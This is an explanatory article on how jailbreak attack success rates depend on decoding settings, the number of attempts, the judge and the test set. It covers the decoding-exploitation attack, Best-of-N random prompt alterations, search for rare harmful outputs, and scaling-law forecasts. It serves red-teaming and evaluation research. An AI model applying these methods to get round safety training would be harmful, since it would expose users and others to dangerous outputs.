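# How jailbreak success rates depend on decoding settings and the number of attempts

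## What an attack success rate counts

A jailbreak is a prompt or procedure that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers compare jailbreaks and target models by attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests in a test set on which an attack succeeds. A judge decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or a second language model with written scoring instructions.

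An ASR is a percentage, and it can differ greatly for the same attack on the same target model (the model under attack), depending on how the tester samples responses and how many tries the attack gets. It is therefore not a fixed property of the model. Both effects result from the way a language model produces text.

### From probabilities to text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, that token joins the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defines the common rules exactly. A made-up example can show what each one does.

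Suppose a target model receives a harmful request, and its reply can start with one of five tokens: "Sorry" with probability 60%, "I" with 25%, "As" with 10%, "Sure" with 4% and "Here" with 1%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so every reply opens with "Sorry". Plain sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so about one reply in twenty opens with "Sure" or "Here". The model computes all later probabilities based on that first token, so the rest of the reply may change too, although the opening alone is not a harmful answer.

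Temperature changes the token probabilities before the draw. The model gives each token a score u, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(u/t), where t is the temperature. This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. At t = 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, which favours the most likely token and lowers the combined probability of "Sure" and "Here" from 5% to 0.4%. Setting t = 2 takes square roots instead and raises their combined probability from 5% to 16%.

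Top-k and top-p sampling exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, then rescales in the same way. (This threshold p is unrelated to the success probability p used later.) With k = 3, or with a top-p threshold of 0.9, our model can open only with "Sorry", "I" or "As".

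| First token | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Temperature 2, then top-p at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 60% | 82.9% | 41.0% | 63.2% | 43.3% |
| I | 25% | 14.4% | 26.4% | 26.3% | 27.9% |
| As | 10% | 2.3% | 16.7% | 10.5% | 17.7% |
| Sure | 4% | 0.4% | 10.6% | 0 | 11.2% |
| Here | 1% | 0.02% | 5.3% | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows why the settings have to be considered together. A top-p threshold of 0.9 excludes "Sure" at the original probabilities but includes it at temperature 2, because the flatter distribution needs four tokens to reach 90%. Top-k with k = 3 would exclude it at any temperature.

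Developers adopted these rules to improve the quality of the text. Holtzman and colleagues found with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that searching for the most probable text led to endless repetition. They also found that sampling from the full distribution led to incoherence, which they blamed on the tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens in the distribution's tail. Practical configurations usually combine several rules. For example, in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight models Llama 2 and Vicuna at temperature 0.8 with k = 40 and a top-p threshold of 0.9.

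Testers cannot always choose the decoding settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires developers to leave out temperature, top-k and top-p, so the company controls the decoding. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, parameter support varies by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models.

Greedy decoding, which testers usually request by setting the temperature to 0, produces output that hardly varies but is not perfectly repeatable on a shared server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation mostly to the load from other users. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on this load. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, and the resulting small differences can change the output.

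### Requests and attempts

An attempt is one response drawn from the target model and scored by the judge. An attack may make many attempts on the same request, and the request usually counts as a success if the judge scores any of them as a success. Nguyen and colleagues state that their attack success rate is a fraction of requests, not of responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, think the name is misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks.

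When an attack success rate (ASR) counts a request as a success if any attempt succeeds, it can be much higher than the fraction of harmful responses. Suppose an evaluation makes ten attempts on each of 100 requests and judges 30 of the 1,000 responses harmful, which is 3%. If those 30 responses come from 30 different requests, the ASR is 30%. If they all come from the same three requests, the ASR is 3%.

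Adding the number of attempts to the abbreviation removes the ambiguity. ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds, so ASR@1 is the single-attempt rate. In the example, the estimated ASR@1 is 3% in both cases, but ASR@10 is 30% in one and 3% in the other. Many papers omit the number. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "ASR" alone to mean ASR@1, whereas Nguyen and colleagues define it over as many attempts as the attack is allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that definitions were often ambiguous and that the published code often omitted the computation.

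An attack success rate depends on the attack, the target model, the requests, the judge, the decoding settings and the budget, which is the limit on attempts, calls to the target model or computation.

An ASR depends on the requests in the test set, and some sets contain questions that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. The set's creators had reported success rates from 31% to 52% with one attempt and no jailbreak. Some of the requests were about using adult dating apps or how paid adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two plainly harmless. A high ASR on such a set may be weak evidence about a model's safety.

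The choice of judge can affect the success rate even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, using 50 requests on each of three models. A keyword rule, which counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase, scored 144 of the 150 cases as successes, or 96.0%. When a language model instead graded how specific and convincing the replies were, it counted 4 as successes, or 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or giving any help.

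Decoding settings affect the chance that a single attempt succeeds, as the toy distribution suggests. The success rate also depends on the budget, which is the number of attempts allowed, and a short calculation shows how.

### Many attempts at a small chance

Let p be the per-attempt success probability on one request. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the chance of success within N attempts by way of its opposite. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

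P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. With 392 attempts, the number of responses per request in a 2023 experiment on decoding settings, it is about 98%. The target model and the success rate per attempt are the same in each case, so reports of 1% and 98% could describe the same behaviour.

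The formula also shows that a single attempt reveals little about rare failures. The model will almost certainly refuse a request with p = 0.001 on the first try, just as it would refuse one on which it never fails. Over 392 attempts, the first request has a 32% chance of at least one success, compared with zero for the second.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is not true of some attacks. If an attack rewrites its prompt after each refusal, its success probability changes between attempts, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe such adaptive methods. Attempts are also not independent when the same prompt is repeated under greedy decoding. The responses are nearly identical, so 392 attempts reveal hardly more than one. Either the prompt or the sampled response has to vary between attempts. Feng and colleagues treat each attempt as a fresh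 draw of the attacker's prompt, the target's response and the judge's verdict, so p includes variation from all three. A judge that sometimes counts a harmless response as a success therefore has more chances to do so as N grows.

The formula also applies to only one request at a time. Because p varies between requests, using the average p in the formula overstates ASR@N for any N above 1, sometimes badly. The correct procedure is to calculate each request's chance of at least one success in N attempts, then average those chances.

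### Estimating ASR@N from recorded attempts

In an experiment nobody knows p. The tester has a record for each request: n attempts, of which c succeeded. One way to find ASR@5 would be to make five attempts per request and see which requests yield a success, but the answer would jump about from one run to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, met the same problem in testing whether a model could write a working program within k tries, a measure called pass@k. Their solution carries over to jailbreaks unchanged. Make more attempts than the budget in question, count the successes, and compute for each request

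1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The average over all requests is the estimate of ASR@N.

If N of the n recorded attempts are picked at random without repeats, there are C(n, N) possible selections. Of these, C(n − c, N) contain only failures, because n − c attempts failed. The formula therefore gives the share of selections that contain at least one success.

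Suppose one of ten recorded attempts succeeded (n = 10, c = 1) and we want to estimate the chance of at least one success in five attempts (N = 5). There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them miss the success. The estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 50%, because a random half of the attempts has an even chance of including the one success.

Chen and colleagues warn that using the observed success rate as p in the earlier formula gives a biased estimate. With one success in ten attempts, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, which is correct if p really is 0.1. But ten attempts at p = 0.1 produce no successes about 35% of the time, one about 39% of the time, and two or more otherwise. Averaged over all these possible outcomes, the shortcut gives only 35%, while the counting estimate gives the true value of 41%. Either estimate may be well off on any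 single request, but the shortcut is too low on average, and adding more requests to the test set does not correct this.

The estimator needs n to be at least N, because it selects N attempts from the n recorded. In practice n should be much larger. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists this as one of two assumptions behind the formula; the other is that the attempts are independent. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate results for up to 100. When N equals n, only one selection is possible, so the estimate for a request is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise.

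The method uses one experiment to estimate the success rate for every number of attempts up to n. The record with one success in ten attempts (n = 10, c = 1) gives 10% for one attempt, 50% for five and 100% for ten. The tester must keep making attempts after the first success for the method to work. Many attacks stop there to save effort, so their logs don't show how many of n attempts would have succeeded.

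## Changing the decoding settings and leaving the request unchanged

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported that safety-trained open-weight models would answer many harmful requests if an attacker changed only the decoding settings. Several later papers describe the experiment, and two groups repeated it, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of trying many times.

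### The 2023 experiment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) lists the 49 settings Huang's team used: 20 temperatures from 0.05 to 1.0, nine top-k values from 1 to 500, and 20 top-p thresholds from 0.05 to 1.0. The team also left the system prompt blank, so the model received none of the standing instructions that developers normally place before the user's text.

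According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the team drew eight responses to each request under each setting, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and a separate classifier judged that response alone to decide whether the request counted as a success. The team reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that optimises a string of characters added to the end of the request.

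Sampling alone can get past a refusal, plausibly because safety training mainly makes a refusal the likely opening. A random draw that lands on another opening could then lead into a harmful answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* compared models before and after safety training and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens of a response. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

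They also repeated the decoding attack on that model with one response per setting, for a total of 49 attempts per request. It succeeded on 84.3% of the requests in MaliciousInstruct, the set that Huang's team had used, and 54.9% of those in another set, HEx-PHI. After the researchers trained the model further on examples in which a response starts harmfully and turns into a refusal, the rates fell to 1.0% and 11.3%, which supports their explanation.

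In ordinary testing, the original model had scored only 1.5% on HEx-PHI. But the attack that raised this to 54.9% changed more than the decoding settings. It also removed the developer's safety-focused system prompt, which the ordinary test had used, and took the worst of 49 responses instead of a single response.

### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues object to the comparison with GCG for a similar reason. GCG ran for 500 optimisation steps on each request, and the experimenters then drew one response to the final prompt. The decoding attack had 392 attempts per request, so even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would almost always succeed. The figures of 89% and 31% therefore measure different things and do not show which attack is more effective. The critics suggest that a closer comparison would try 392 of the 500 prompts GCG produced along the way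 and count a success if any of them worked.

The scoring model makes little difference to this argument, because the success rate was only modestly higher when Chouldechova and colleagues had the final classifier examine every response directly. The 89% is therefore close to an ASR@392, with the attempts spread over 49 settings.

They then ran the experiment again on Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat with the same 100 requests. This time they drew 49 responses under every setting and added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0. This let them calculate the single-attempt rate and the 49-attempt rate for each setting separately.

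On the 13B model, ASR@1 stayed near 20% under almost every setting and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 rose with temperature, k and the top-p threshold. On the 7B model, ASR@1 rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings had some direct effect there. Chouldechova and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the large gains came from combining varied output with many attempts, and that this partly contradicts the 2023 claim that certain settings make a model more vulnerable.

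### How the average can stay still while ASR@49 rises

A setting can raise the success rate over 49 attempts without changing the single-attempt rate, because the same average can come from very different distributions of success across requests, as in the earlier example of 30 harmful responses. The three invented cases below each have 100 requests.

| Chance of success per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@49 |
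|---|---|---|
| 20 requests always succeed, 80 never do | 20% | 20% |
| 15 always succeed, 50 have a 10% chance, 35 never succeed | 20% | about 65% |
| All 100 have a 20% chance | 20% | nearly 100% |

In the top row, more attempts don't raise the success rate, because every request gives the same result each time. Greedy decoding produces roughly this pattern whatever the model's probabilities are. In the bottom row, each attempt at any request has an 80% chance of failing, but the chance of failing 49 times in a row is 0.8^49, or about 1 in 56,000.

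Chouldechova and colleagues estimated each request's chance of success against Llama 2 separately. As the temperature rose, the chance fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to a small value for others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but over 49 attempts, even a small chance per attempt can make at least one success much more likely.

The same reasoning gives a baseline for judging other jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests from the jailbreak comparison discussed above and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0. Within 50 responses, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison scored 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and many scored below 60%. The original comparison also reported a 31% baseline for unaltered requests to this model, but it used only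 a single attempt.

The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, and the set includes the harmless requests described earlier. Still, a jailbreak scored by the best of 50 tries ought to have a higher success rate than the plain request scored the same way.

### Temperature with a single attempt

A cleaner test of temperature holds the number of attempts at one and changes only the temperature. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) did this to check their main results, which they had collected at temperature 0. They reran their three strongest attacks on GPT-4 at temperature 1, using 32 harmful requests and averaging over five responses per request. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) made a similar comparison on newer open-weight models. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*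 (2024) reports how often its baseline models responded unsafely under greedy decoding and with one sample at temperature 1.

| Test | Target model | Greedy or temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, strongest attack | GPT-4 | 94% | 84% |
| Wei and colleagues, role-play attack | GPT-4 | 75% | 76% |
| Wei and colleagues, another combined attack | GPT-4 | 69% | 74% |
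| *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* | Qwen2.5-32B | 87.4% | 90.1% |
| *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* | Nemotron-3-Nano | 53.3% | 53.9% |
| *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* | Gemma | 10.8% | 25.2% |
| *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* | Llama | 5.2% | 14.4% |

Wei and colleagues considered their results qualitatively unchanged. The ten-point fall for the strongest attack amounts to about three of the 32 requests. They measured the average single-attempt success rate for prompts that already work well, so their results are weak evidence about plain requests that a model nearly always refuses. When they instead counted a request as a success if any of its 15 responses succeeded (five for each of three attacks), 31 of the 32 requests succeeded.

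By contrast, the unsafe rate on Gemma and Llama more than doubled with one sample. Part of the difference may come from greedy decoding, which behaves a little like rounding. A request with a 20% chance of success under sampling will usually fail under greedy decoding, and one with an 80% chance will usually succeed. Switching to sampling would then raise a low ASR and reduce a high one. That fits the results for Gemma, Llama and the strongest attack on GPT-4, but not the small rise on Qwen2.5-32B.

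Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested four attacks on five open-weight models and found that raising the target's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the attack success rate by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. They conclude that testers need not report temperature, which seems too strong. They used only ten requests, so each request accounts for ten points in a single run, and an 18-point shift would be enough to reverse many published comparisons. Their finding is evidence against a general rule that higher temperatures raise the single-attempt success rate.

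### Searching for harmful answers instead of sampling them

Random sampling can miss a harmful answer that the model produces very rarely. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) built a program, which they call a jailbreak oracle, to search for such answers directly. Given a model, a request and a set of decoding settings, it tries to find one harmful response whose probability is above a threshold.

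The minimum probability has to depend on length, because each extra token lowers a text's probability. So the researchers measured the probability of a typical response of each length and, in most of their tests, accepted harmful responses that were at least one ten-thousandth as probable. The program first draws ten ordinary samples. If none is harmful, it explores possible next tokens branch by branch, starting with the partial responses that a judge model scores as most promising, and stops after ten minutes.

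On Llama 3.1 8B at its default settings (temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9), the search found a harmful response for 24.2% of 128 requests. With top-k sampling, it found one for more than 90%, whether k was 5, 10 or 20.

The sampling rules explain much of this gap. Suppose a refusal token has a 95% probability at the start of a reply. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only that token, so the reply has to open with it. Top-k with k = 5 also keeps the next four most likely tokens, however improbable they are, and the search can follow each of them.

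A discovery rate of 90% means that at least one sufficiently probable harmful text exists for 90% of the requests. It does not mean that 90% of responses are harmful, or that ordinary sampling would soon find a harmful one. The per-attempt success probability p is the total probability of all harmful responses, whereas the search stops at the first one it finds. When Lin and colleagues used plain random sampling on the same model at its default settings, processing as many tokens as the search had, they succeeded on 11.7% of requests, compared with 24.2% for the search.

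The search also raised success rates for prompts that existing jailbreaks had already altered. One set of GCG prompts succeeded on 25.0% of requests against Llama 3.1 under greedy decoding and on 39.1% with the search. For prompts that another attack had written for Qwen 3, the rate rose from 13.3% to 46.9%. Many prompts that fail under greedy decoding can therefore still produce harmful responses when decoding is not greedy.

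For 30 of the 128 requests, the search found nothing at Llama 3.1 8B's default settings but succeeded under the alternatives. Lin and colleagues take this as support for a suggestion by Huang's team that safety training had been fitted too closely to the default settings. The evidence for this further conclusion is weaker. At the default settings, the search ran out of time on 69.5% of requests for this model, so finding nothing was often inconclusive. A low temperature with a top-p threshold also removes unlikely openings, which would hide the responses found under the alternatives even if the training had not been fitted to any particular settings.

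### What greedy testing misses

Varying the settings may not have been essential to the 2023 result, because many attempts under one setting can also greatly increase the number of requests that get a harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, drawing 10,000 responses to each at a fixed temperature of 1.0. Depending on the model, the number of requests with at least one harmful response was 6 to 60 times the number found with a single greedy response.

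The settings still affect how quickly repeated attempts find a failure. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of 100 requests. The attack success rate rose with the number of responses when temperature was fixed. With 64 responses, it also rose with temperature and with the top-p threshold. They attribute all three trends to sampling more of the model's unlikely responses rather than to any particular setting. Because they varied the settings only at 64 responses, their results don't show whether a single response became more dangerous.

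Newer models show the same contrast between one attempt and several. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, including members of the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 families, on prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding. At temperature 2.0, the models still refused in 91.9% of single samples on average. But within ten samples, 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

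If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each sample, about 57% of prompts would have lost it at least once in ten samples. The lower observed figures suggest that the failures are concentrated on certain prompts, although some of the gap may come from incoherent output, which did not count as a preserved refusal. The experiment also measured refusal rather than harm. Some of the prompts were harmless and the models had refused them unnecessarily, so answering them is not a safety failure.

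Huang's team was therefore right that testing a model with greedy decoding can make it look safer than it is, and experiments on several later models support this. The team could not show that any one setting was responsible, because it pooled 49 settings and counted the worst of 392 responses. When later researchers separated the effect of the settings from that of repeated attempts, the success rate for a single attempt sometimes rose with temperature, sometimes fell and often hardly changed, while the rate over many attempts rose much more reliably. Attempts can also vary because the prompt changes, as in the Best-of-N attack, which alters the prompt on every try and works even at temperature 0.

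## Best-of-N: success as the number of attempts grows

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tests the Best-of-N (BoN) attack. In the text version, a program randomly shuffles letters inside words, switches capitals and replaces an occasional character in a harmful request, but keeps the request readable. It sends the altered request to the target model and passes the response to a judge. If the judge finds no harmful answer, the program makes a new set of random changes to the original request and tries again. The loop ends when the judge finds a harmful answer or after N attempts.

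The attack doesn't need access to the model's internals. It also doesn't use earlier refusals to choose later attempts, so each attempt on a request has the same chance of success and the formula for independent attempts applies.

### The 2024 test

Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each at temperature 1. GPT-4o judged the responses. The researchers then read every response it flagged and counted a success if the response gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

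With many attempts, even a small error rate in the judge can inflate the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues apply the formula for independent attempts to these errors. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses as harmful, the chance of at least one false success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000.

| Target model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
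| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% |

A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models date from 2024, so these percentages are not estimates for current models. Best-of-N also reached a 52% success rate on a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that acts inside the model to interrupt harmful output. It reached 56% on GPT-4o when the requests were sent as images of altered text instead of typed.

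The figures for 100 and 1,000 attempts are probably somewhat too high. Hughes and colleagues ran the loop once per request and estimated the results for smaller budgets by drawing attempts at random from each record. A run that stops at its first success always contains one success, so a run that succeeds early by luck overstates the request's success rate. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, successes make up nearly 5% of such a record on average. The 10,000-attempt figures don't have this bias because they use the whole run.

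### What the alterations contribute

To test whether the alterations mattered, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request unaltered 500 times at temperature 1. Best-of-N with the same number of attempts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model. (The paper's text and cost table appear to swap the 500-attempt rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is unclear which model had the 22-fold gain.) At temperature 0, resampling the unaltered text hardly helped.

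Hughes and colleagues then kept the alterations and lowered the temperature to 0. Repeated attempts can still produce different responses under greedy decoding because each altered prompt is a different input. The success rate after 10,000 attempts fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between. They call the drop surprisingly small, which is fair for Claude 3 Opus, but the rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by more than half.

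A prompt that succeeds once often fails when the attacker sends it again. The researchers resampled each successful prompt 100 times and recorded how often it produced another harmful response:

| Target model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
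| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never, which the averages don't show. Some of the original successes were therefore chance results from prompts whose most likely response was still a refusal. A high ASR@10,000 means that most requests got a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 attempts, but the attacker may still not have a prompt that works reliably.

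Hughes and colleagues found no clear link between the content of a request and the alterations that worked on it, but some requests were consistently harder than others. When the researchers ranked requests by the number of attempts each one took, the rankings for most pairs of models had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. These differences in difficulty determine how the success rate grows with N.

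### The fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate for most models closely followed

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the rate after N attempts, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law: each tenfold increase in N multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor, 10^(−b). When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded.

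For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extrapolating the power law from 100 and 1,000 attempts closely predicts the ASR at 10,000. The value of −log(ASR) falls from 0.887 at 100 attempts to 0.467 at 1,000, a factor of 0.526, which corresponds to b = 0.28. Multiplying by 0.526 again gives 0.246 at 10,000 attempts, or an ASR of 78.2%, compared with a measured rate of 78.0%.

To test such forecasts, Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the rate at 10,000. The mean error for text was 4.4 percentage points, and the forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final rates. The measured curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, however, flattened at large N, which they attribute to hand-checking. The loop stopped when the judge marked a success, so if a reader then overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure even though it had attempts left.

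"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" suggests that the method may eventually succeed on any request. A forecast over only a tenfold increase in attempts is weak support for that claim, which the paper partly acknowledges by calling for tests at much larger N.

### Why the average rises more slowly than the formula suggests

The power law is surprising at first because the chance that all N attempts at a single request fail, (1 − p)^N, shrinks exponentially. In the data from the 2024 test, Schaeffer and colleagues found this exponential decline for individual requests, but the average over the same requests followed a much slower power law.

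This happens because p varies widely between requests. Suppose every request has p = 0.0505. Then ASR@1 is 5.05% and ASR@100 is 99%. If instead half the requests have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001, ASR@1 is still 5.05%, but ASR@100 is only 55%, because nearly all the easy requests have succeeded and fewer than a tenth of the hard ones have. ASR@1000 is 82%.

With just two groups, the curve becomes exponential once only the hard group is left. A power law lasts only if there are always harder requests left. After N attempts, the remaining requests are mostly those whose per-attempt success probability p is below about 1/N. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share below 1/N follows a power law, proportional to N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this condition on the density is sufficient for a power law and, under mild assumptions, also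 necessary.

The same explanation accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, where the success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request to this model had succeeded within the budget of attempts, so there was no group of extremely hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

If the distribution of p determines the curve, a tester can estimate that distribution and calculate the curve from it. But 100 attempts cannot distinguish p = 0.001 from p = 0.00001, since both will usually give no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a distribution that assigns the right share of requests to values of p too small to measure. On artificial data with a known exponent b, their method's relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting the curve directly.

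### Forecasting from 100 attempts

Feng and colleagues developed a similar method, SABER, for predicting the success rate after many attempts. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution across requests, with density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1). The constant α controls how many requests have very small p, and β controls how many have p near 1.

The tester makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. For large N, the share of requests with no success is then approximately a constant times N^(−α). Dividing this expression at N by the same expression at n removes the constant and gives

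ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α.

For example, suppose ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.4. At 1,000 attempts, n/N is 0.1, and 0.1^0.4 is about 0.40. The share of requests that have not succeeded falls from 40% to about 16%, so ASR@1000 is about 84%.

A small α means slow growth, because more requests have a tiny chance of success. With α = 0.2, the same calculation gives 75%, and with α = 0.8 it gives 94%. One sentence in the paper wrongly states that risk grows rapidly when α is small. This is inconsistent with the paper's own formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate. Starting from 60% at 100 attempts, reaching 95% takes about 18,000 attempts if α is 0.4 but only about 1,350 if α is 0.8.

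Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, including the text alterations from Best-of-N. They used two target models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, and two automated judges, which gave 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. SABER predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. The naive method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts, had a mean error of 12.04 points.

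The naive method underestimates the success rate because it sets p = 0 for any request with no successes in 100 attempts, and so predicts that the request will never succeed. For the text alterations on GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts was 92.6%. The naive method predicted 77.2%, and SABER predicted 89.4%.

Feng and colleagues point out that the fitted α is specific to one combination of attack, target, judge and request set, so a tester cannot reuse it for another. The request set doesn't have to be large, though. The mean error was 2.1 points with 80 requests instead of 159, and 2.9 points with 40.

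### Is the curve really a power law?

SABER assumes a power law at large N, because every Beta distribution produces one. Two papers from 2026 dispute the power law, for different reasons.

An attacker who strengthens the prompt before sampling many responses can need far fewer attempts. When Hughes and colleagues put a long series of examples of harmful compliance before the request, Best-of-N needed 274 attempts instead of about 6,000 to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) asked whether a stronger prompt also changes the form of the curve relating success rate to the number of attempts.

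Without a jailbreak, the share of requests that never succeeded in N attempts fell roughly as a power law, N^(−ν). With strong attacks, it fell as N^(−ν)e^(−μN), where ν and μ are fitted constants. The exponential factor eventually makes this share fall much faster.

They attribute the difference to the hardest requests. The power law continues indefinitely if some requests have a per-attempt success probability p arbitrarily close to zero, but it eventually breaks down if the attack raises p to at least some fixed minimum for every request. With a minimum of 1%, for instance, the failure share after N attempts is at most 0.99^N, or about 0.004% after 1,000 attempts.

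*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* tested models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on requests from HarmBench and a similar set, AdvBench, using prompts from automated attacks including GCG. The exponential term did not hold for every model. Halder and colleagues report that a stronger model, which they name GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law under attack, while Llama 3.2 3B clearly departed from it. They scored the main comparisons with an automated judge, Mistral-7B. They also built a theoretical model, based on the physics of disordered magnets, that reproduces both patterns, but it generates strings of only two possible tokens and is much simpler than a real language model.

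Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent is not fixed. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across requests, so extremely small values of p are rarer than a power law requires, and the exponent slowly increases as N grows.

Biroli tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on requests from AdvBench. The largest experiments used 400 requests and two Qwen2.5 models, with 10,000 attempts per request. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000 under one judge, and from 0.13 to 0.65 under a stricter one, whereas under a power law it would have stayed constant.

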